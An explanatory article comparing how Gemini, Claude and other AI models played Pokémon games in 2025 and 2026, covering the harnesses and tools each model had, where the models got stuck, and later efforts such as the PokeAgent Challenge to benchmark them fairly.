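Conclusions drawn from failure need the same caution. In early 2025, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* took Claude's struggles as proof that models still lacked the executive function that general intelligence would require. It suggested that such intelligence would need some new paradigm to arrive within two years. Gemini, a different model with a more helpful harness, then finished the game without a new paradigm. This showed that a model could finish the game without much executive function, but not that Gemini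 had as much as general intelligence would require.

Some of Gemini's admirers accept that finishing Pokémon is not very hard, and that a small network trained for the purpose had already done it. They were impressed that Gemini had managed it without any training for the task. If so, the result would be evidence that skills from other work, such as writing code, carry over to an activity as different as exploring a cave.

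Google has not confirmed the premise. According to its technical report, Gemini 2.5 was trained by reinforcement learning in diverse and complex environments, including some that required many steps and the use of tools. The report does not specify whether any of them were games. Hershey addressed the question for Anthropic's Claude in an interview with Ars Technica, quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon*. He attributed Claude's play "purely" to other things it understood about the world, but his answer does not establish whether the same is true of Gemini.

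NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* reports a stricter standard for general game-playing ability, under which an AI would have to learn an unfamiliar game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. Run 2 took more than 400 hours. A faster run would not have met the standard either, because Pokémon Blue was not unfamiliar to Gemini. Even if the model had never practiced on a game, its training data included text about this one, and people have been publishing guides to it since the 1990s.

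## Claude's attempt, and later runs with less help

Anthropic was using Pokémon Red to promote its models before Zhang began his stream. According to TechRadar, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it used the game to show off the model's training as an agent and its extended thinking, the reasoning Claude generates before it answers. The demonstration took about 35,000 actions and covered a small part of the game. David Hershey, who had more or less invented the test, also streamed the model's play on Twitch as Claude Plays Pokémon.

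By mid-April, Claude's stream was far behind Gemini's, even though Claude had taken about three times as many actions. Claude had made almost no progress for three weeks. According to *Research Notes*, it kept getting lost in Mt. Moon, using a Diglett to dig back to the entrance and starting again, more than 100 times in all.

### Different tools and different information

| Mid-April 2025 | Gemini Plays Pokémon | Claude Plays Pokémon |
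|---|---|---|
| Badges | five | three |
| Actions | about 68,000 | about 215,000 |
| Screen | screenshot with a grid, plus a text label for each tile | screenshot with coordinates, open tiles in cyan and blocked tiles in red |
| Map beyond the screen | text map of every tile seen so far | none |
| Navigation tool | pathfinder, which plans routes across explored areas | tool that walks to a chosen tile on the screen |

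Both models received information beyond the picture itself about where they could walk. Claude had to read it from colored squares on an image, while Gemini received it as text, which both models handled much better.

People who followed both streams disagreed about which navigation tool was stronger. Claude's was arguably better because it always worked if the model picked a tile the player could reach, while Gemini mostly moved by itself and its pathfinder could make mistakes. Others argued that Claude still had to know where it was going. A Game Boy screen shows only ten tiles by nine, and the way around a wall often leads off the edge. Gemini's pathfinder could plan a route halfway across an explored map, and could probably get through a maze in a turn or two when the same maze took Claude all day. A quick crossing also gave the model less time to forget why it was crossing.

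The second argument seems stronger, since Claude lost most of its time in places much larger than a screen. Having the tool also didn't necessarily mean the model would use it. When *Research Notes* tested a similar tool, Claude at first almost never chose it.

Julian Bradshaw, who wrote about both streams that April, concluded that the runs could not show which model was better. The models had different information and tools, Zhang was still changing his harness, and neither developer had published the full code. Luck also mattered, as the time Claude took to get out of Mt. Moon had varied wildly between attempts. Bradshaw thought Pokémon would be a good test only once models could manage it mostly without specialized tools.

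One reader called this a straw man because nobody had claimed the comparison was rigorous. That was true of Kilpatrick's post, but less so of Pichai's. Zhang agreed with Bradshaw. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, he asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark and wrote, "You can't really make direct comparisons".

### Three models on one basic harness

That spring, an anonymous hobbyist tried a more equal comparison, described in *Research Notes*, by testing Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the same harness. The hobbyist had built it from a basic version released by Hershey. The harness drew coordinates and colored tiles on the screenshot, let the model attach permanent labels to places, and marked where the player had recently been.

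Even this harness had to differ slightly among the three models. Claude worked well with the game's text in about seven separate pieces. Gemini did not consistently take the screenshot into account unless the text came before it as one long string. o3 often missed information that arrived as the result of a tool call, so the hobbyist moved that information to a separate message.

Claude had the worst vision but was quicker to detect when its own claims were nonsense. Gemini was somewhat better at recognizing exits and Pokémon Centers. o3 produced some of the most impressive play, once walking straight to the bedroom stairs that the other models could not find, but it persisted in its mistakes. It spent 800 actions, at a cost of about $100, treating something else as a Pokémon Center.

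The hobbyist rated Gemini slightly above Claude but was not convinced that it was meaningfully better. Gemini's lead on the streams might have been due to one tree that the player has to cut down. Claude could not tell this tree apart from the trees around it, and nobody had yet checked whether Gemini could.

The trial is weak evidence about the full game, because the hobbyist kept adjusting the harness and, at about $30 for 2,000 steps, could afford to test only the opening areas. Still, if Gemini had been as far ahead of Claude as the badge counts implied, some of that lead should have been visible on a shared harness. The trial therefore supports the view that Zhang's harness accounted for much of the gap.

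### Gemini builds its own tools

After the two Blue runs, Zhang gave Gemini less ready-made help. *Continual Harness*, by Karten and colleagues, reports that when the stream moved to Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, he replaced the prewritten specialists with general tools that let the model define its own specialists, run code and edit a notepad. Gemini beat the Elite Four on hard mode in August 2025 and won its fourth battle against the Champion.

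These tools also gave the model new ways to get stuck. Later in August, Gemini tried to use Fly to reach the Power Plant, which is not a Fly destination, and wrote a tool to work the menu. The harness ran such tools only if the model entered "tool" in place of a button. Gemini entered "Down", so the harness pressed Down, and Gemini concluded that its tool was working. It repeated the same output 842 times. The episode lasted about three and a half hours, until the cursor had passed every town and returned to the first.

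In late 2025, Zhang raced Google's new Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that had finished Blue, and described the results in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Crystal is a longer game than Blue, with 16 badges. Both models played it in the same harness, which made the race the closest thing to a controlled comparison of two models on a full Pokémon game.

Karten and colleagues, who include Zhang, report that Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in roughly half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro and with about 60 per cent fewer tokens. It was also much better at giving up a wrong idea. The models differed most at the Olivine Lighthouse, a tower with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits as dangerous, but after its safer ideas failed, it stepped into one and found the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on false assumptions, as it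 had when it looked for the Tea in Blue, and took 16,403 turns to get its fourth badge.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat Red, the hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still had four badges. It describes the newer model as at least twice as fast, but also mentions an eightfold difference. The latter presumably compares Gemini 3 Pro's 1.88 billion tokens with a projection of over 15 billion for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That projection extrapolates from the progress of a model that was badly stuck, so the comparison of early milestones is more reliable.

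Gemini 3 Pro also made better use of screenshots. In the eighth gym, it got stuck in a loop because the RAM data did not show which boulders had already fallen, and it escaped by looking at the screenshot. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played Blue, removing the screenshots had made little difference to how well it played.

The race had only one run per model, and each model wrote its own tools along the way, so their harnesses diverged from a shared starting point. Time in days is also a poor measure, because Google's servers were often overloaded and Gemini 3 Pro lost more time to this than 2.5 Pro did. More runs would have been expensive. In the online discussion *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, one reader put the cost of the winning run at $22,560. That estimate applies the higher price for text the model writes to every token, so the real cost was probably much lower.

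Other readers wondered whether Google had trained the newer model on Pokémon after the publicity, and doubted that Zhang's instruction to ignore prior knowledge had any effect. Zhang had some evidence that it did. Gemini 3 Pro struggled with a shutter puzzle during play, but usually gave the right solution when he asked about it in a separate chat. The instruction may have kept the model from using this knowledge, or the model may have failed to apply it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had with Full Heal.

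Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue again with a much weaker harness. Zhang had removed the minimap, the ready-made pathfinder and boulder specialist, and the data on which tiles the player could cross. One close follower of the streams considered the reduced harness comparable to Claude's. Finishing without these aids answered much of the 2025 criticism, since they had seemed to do most of the model's work for it.

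The model could still write Python scripts to find routes. This was a considerable advantage over the 2025 pathfinder, which ran no code, though a model deserves most of the credit for a good pathfinder it writes itself. In a separate experiment, Karten and colleagues measured the navigation routines that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for itself. At first, the best tenth produced routes almost 50 per cent longer than the shortest possible, but the excess soon fell below 10 per cent.

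### Claude finishes Pokémon Red

Hershey gave Claude fewer tools than Zhang gave Gemini. For most of 2025, the successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck at roughly the same point it had. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to get well beyond that point. Viewers followed its progress in steps, each one turn of reasoning followed by an action.

Opus 4.5 was persistent but very slow. It spent about 8,000 steps circling the fourth gym without finding the tree it had to cut, then left and completed the Rocket Hideout. When it came back, it found the tree almost at once. Silph Co. took it more than 50,000 steps, longer than the whole game up to that point. The Card Key was lying on the floor, and the model treated items on the floor as worthless. The mansion on Cinnabar Island took another 112,000 steps, because the model kept writing down wrong conclusions about which barriers each switch opened.

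It finally stalled in Victory Road, where it did not recognize the switches in the boulder puzzles. Opus 4.6 got there in far fewer steps, about 30,000, but then stalled at the same puzzles for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach.

Some viewers thought Opus 4.6 could not see the switches, but others had watched it notice that a tile looked different and dismiss the tile as an item or a decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like and used the note on later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. Poor vision was probably part of the problem, but a player looking for somewhere to put a boulder should have started with the one tile that looked different.

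Opus 4.7 recognized the switches and finished the game in May 2026, a year after Gemini's first completion. Hershey had also changed the harness for this run, letting Claude zoom in on part of the screen, save screenshots and send more button presses in a single turn. Over the life of the stream, Hershey had reduced the help in other ways, removing a second instance of Claude that criticized the main one, some hints about how to interpret the picture, and much of the general advice in the prompt.

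The zoom tool was probably not decisive, because Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. The saved screenshots helped a little, such as when the model tried to tell a Pokémon Center from a shop. The extra button presses saved many steps, so the step count is hard to compare with earlier runs. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to cover the same ground.

Opus 4.7 was also lucky that it had made room in its bag by throwing away the item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier versions of Claude had often used Dig to leave a cave when they were confused, and lost all their progress in it. Nobody has run the older models in the newest harness, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the harness, as with Gemini's two runs in 2025. But Opus 4.7 got through Victory Road without a map of the cave or a separate agent for boulder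 puzzles, both of which Gemini had needed in some form a year earlier.

### Playing from the picture alone

Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, with even less help from Anthropic. It received only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or game state from RAM. In 2025, models had trouble finding the stairs in the first room even with colored tiles to guide them.

A blogger repeated Anthropic's experiment as far as the first badge and described it in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased*. The blogger had to infer its harness from public clues, so the two set-ups may have differed. The blogger shared Bradshaw's objection to elaborate harnesses.

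Even without the harness, a model can still draw on what it read in training. During the FireRed replication, Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game mentioned it. In *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger attributes about half of the model's fluency to memorized walkthroughs. The follow-up experiment therefore used the same model and harness on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game that is essentially absent from the training data. Its Chinese translation came out in January 2026.

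Google has since moved on to Minecraft, a less linear game. Leong (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, reports that four Gemini 4 agents completed it from scratch, without human help or game-specific modifications. Four agents working together are a different test from one model playing alone, but the result is further evidence that custom help for each game is becoming less necessary.

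### A shared test

The streams never produced a standard way to compare models. In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, published in March 2026, Karten and colleagues criticize the streams for not separating the harness's contribution from the model's. They point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro's result was reported in hours and GPT-5's in steps (6,470). They also ask whether Gemini 3 Pro's completion in 173 hours was better than Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road, which can't be determined from the published numbers.

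Their alternative has two tracks. In the battling track, programs play competitive Pokémon matches against each other on a dedicated server. The speedrunning track is closer to the streams. Each program plays Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, and its ranking depends on how many of 15 milestones it reaches and how quickly. The game does not pause while a model reasons, so slow reasoning loses time. The environment supplies the party's levels and health but not the state of puzzles or the positions of moving obstacles.

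To separate harness from model, Karten and colleagues classify each system by the information it receives, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets and any extra training. They also timed five leading models in one harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, though it needed more actions than Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models, and GPT-5.2 fell between Claude and the Gemini models in both time and cost.

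A competition in the second half of 2025 attracted more than 100 teams. Of the 22 with valid speedrunning entries, six reached every milestone. The winning team, Heatz, had a language model break the route into subgoals and write a script for each. The team then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. Its program finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds. The best entry that relied on a language model during play took 1 hour 29 minutes, slightly longer than the average human player, and the best human speedrunner took 18 minutes.

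The ranking depends on whether teams are compared by time or by steps. A team called Deepest came fifth by time but needed only 649 steps, while the winner needed 1,608. Comparing Gemini's hours with Claude's steps could be misleading for the same reason.

Specialized programs also won the battling track. A model's skill at battling had little to do with its performance on other tests. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models' battle results with their scores on standard benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained 91 per cent of the variation in the benchmark scores but only 27 per cent of the variation in battle results.

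The speedrunning track is a much fairer comparison than the streams, but it tests less. The route to the first gym takes hundreds or thousands of steps, far fewer than a full game, so a model has less time to accumulate false beliefs. A single harness may also suit some models better than others.

Without any harness, leading models made almost no progress. Even models that did well in the harness built for Pokémon struggled in ready-made programming harnesses, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. But a harness doesn't have to be elaborate. With the bare setup in *Continual Harness*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got through nearly all of a longer route in the same game.
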